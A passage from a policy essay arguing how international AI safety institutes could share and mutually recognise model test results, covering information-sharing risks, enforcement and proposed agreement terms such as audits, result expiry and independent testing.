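This is broadly right for difficult tests of hacking or biology, but not for the rest of the work. Adan and colleagues note that automated grading in the 2025 test of AI agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and the Kenyan institute, whose staff knew Kiswahili, did not control the grading tools, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little power to correct them. An institute could correct such errors without a large computing budget.

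*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that institutes specialise. For example, one could study the inner workings of models and another how much models help people with biology. Specialisation saves little work if every institute repeats the specialist's tests, so it depends on institutes being willing to accept each other's results.

Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which all the institutes rely on the same methods and share the same mistakes. A method can also become hard to change once several governments have adopted it.

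If each institute missed 30% of serious flaws, two institutes testing independently would both miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3), and three would all miss less than 3%. If all three used the same test, or two accepted the third's result, they would still miss 30%. Real institutes are never fully independent, so a second test would help less than this calculation suggests, but relying entirely on one test eliminates the benefit.

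Institutes should standardise how they record and report tests but remain free to attack a model in different ways. They could accept one another's results on well-understood benchmarks and spend the time they save on new attacks. Mutual recognition should probably cover red-teaming of safeguards last, because a second team may find what the first one missed, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

### Sharing now depends on goodwill

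Institutes need companies' consent both to see unreleased models and to pass on what they learn. Governments can also interfere, as the break in British access in September 2026 showed. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the October reversal, which left developers free to share models with Britain again but did not oblige them to.

A framework could make this worse. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and Adan and colleagues warned in 2024 that they might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if an institute planned to share its results widely. Thurnherr adds that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and that a leaked test method could help criminals draw dangerous abilities out of a model. If a framework gave ten institutes the right to see everything, companies might soon share little with them.

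Thurnherr proposes sorting information by whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

| Risk of sharing | Examples | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Testing software, evaluation standards, definitions of incidents, lessons from setting up an institute | Share with the whole Network by default |
| Uncertain | Detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts, test results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
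| High | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with particular allies |

This scheme is sensible, and it limits what a framework for all ten members could do. Governments most want results from before a model's release, and Thurnherr would keep those from the Network. Adan and colleagues similarly suggested keeping some methods for national security tests among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Wide agreement is therefore realistic mainly for models that are already public.

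At least some of the companies are open to formal terms. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports that OpenAI called on the United States in September 2026 to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI. Rai also describes reported talks between OpenAI and Anthropic on a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each company would get access to the other's commercial models but could not keep data from the tests. If two competitors can consider such terms, companies could probably accept strict rules on what government testers share. But the talks covered only models already on sale and had not produced an agreement when Rai reported on them.

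### A written framework would change conduct

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for a framework agreement. The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States did not stop the White House from asking companies to withhold models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris Call. Supporters of international agreements have yet to solve this problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* describes earlier work on harmonising civilian AI rules and continuing research on how to verify that governments keep their agreements.

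In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* called the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. The American and British institutes have since tested Kimi K3 together, so the withdrawal was not complete. But they worked outside the Network, which fits the view that a multilateral agreement matters less than a working relationship between two teams.

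The chemical system suggests that an agreement can influence governments without relying on goodwill or punishment. Countries that inspect their laboratories get something valuable in return, which they lose if they stop. An AI framework would need a similar reward, such as access to partners' data or a company's right to submit one test to several governments. A general promise to cooperate offers neither, so a government loses little by ignoring it.

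Even a well-designed reward would probably affect routine work more than crises. It could lead an institute to keep better logs, but it would not stop a president who believed a model threatened national security. The OECD's system has had an easier task because few chemical tests matter to competition between great powers.

The American institute's mandate to resist foreign regulation is a further obstacle to a framework agreement. The US government would reject any framework that looked like the beginning of a world regulator.

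Mutual recognition, however, could reduce the foreign regulation that American companies face, if the EU accepted an American test instead of requiring its own. The Biden administration made a version of this argument when the Network began. It wanted to avoid, in NIST's words, a "patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The present administration could make almost the same argument, and it would give up little in return because it has no compulsory test of its own to waive.

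The Trump administration's position on compulsory rules may be softening too. The Business Times reported in October that Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Requiring these reports is much less than accepting another country's tests. But common definitions of incidents would help the administration collect the reports, and definitions are among the easiest things to share.

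### Terms for a feasible agreement

A workable agreement would promise much less than the phrase "mutual recognition" suggests. It would also start with the easier subjects. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges shared protocols a less difficult area for cooperation between rivals than evaluations. The same order makes sense among allies, who could agree on how to report a test before they agree to rely on it. The precedents and objections point to these terms:

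- **Scope:** Start with hacking tests of open-weight models after their release. These need no company's permission, and the British and American institutes have already duplicated some of this work by testing GLM-5.2 separately.
- **Acceptance:** Accept a partner's data in place of a repeat test, but let each government decide what they mean. Accept evidence that a model can do something dangerous first, and evidence that it cannot only after the institutes have checked one another's methods.
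- **Records:** Give partners the full logs, the model version and the settings, so that they can repeat part of the test.
- **Inspection:** Have staff from another institute visit each testing team every year or two and audit at least one completed test.
- **Expiry:** Apply each result only to the version tested, and review it after six months or when a much better method appears.
- **Confidentiality:** Sort information by risk, as Thurnherr proposes, and ask companies for permission to share when they sign an access agreement.
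- **Independence:** Have each leading institute reserve part of its time, perhaps a fifth, for tests that it does not coordinate with anyone.
- **Participation:** Let institutes use results without producing them, but give every member the right to propose tests and to lead work on its own languages.
- **Changes:** Let a technical committee update the methods without a new political agreement.
- **Refusal:** Allow a government to reject a result or withhold information for security reasons, but require it to tell its partners that it has done so.

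A partner institute could check a large test by rerunning a random sample of its tasks, which takes far less time than repeating the whole test. If a software fault spoils 10% of the tasks and the partner reruns 20, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The partner would still have to recognise the fault, and a rerun would not reveal a flaw in the method that both institutes share.

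A non-binding text, rather than a treaty, could cover most of these terms, with separate contracts for confidential material. Governments could make acceptance of data binding later, if the audits went well. This caution seems right because the field's methods are so new. The chemical system took the opposite order, requiring countries to accept data eight years before it required them to inspect laboratories.

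A framework agreement could begin with three members instead of ten. Britain, Canada and Australia each already have an agreement with the other two, and all belong to the Five Eyes, so they have channels for sensitive information. They could combine their three agreements into one text and invite others to join. Britain would supply most of the frontier tests at first, so the agreement would initially be closer to one-way recognition. Australia has run its own tests in two Network exercises and could check some of the British work.

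The United States could take part in this first stage without changing its policy much, because it already publishes assessments of Chinese open-weight models. It would need to share its logs as well as its scores with partners, and accept some of their data in return. The EU AI Office could join on different terms. Because the AI Act gives it authority over companies, it could specify which tests it would accept as evidence and which records developers would have to submit with them.
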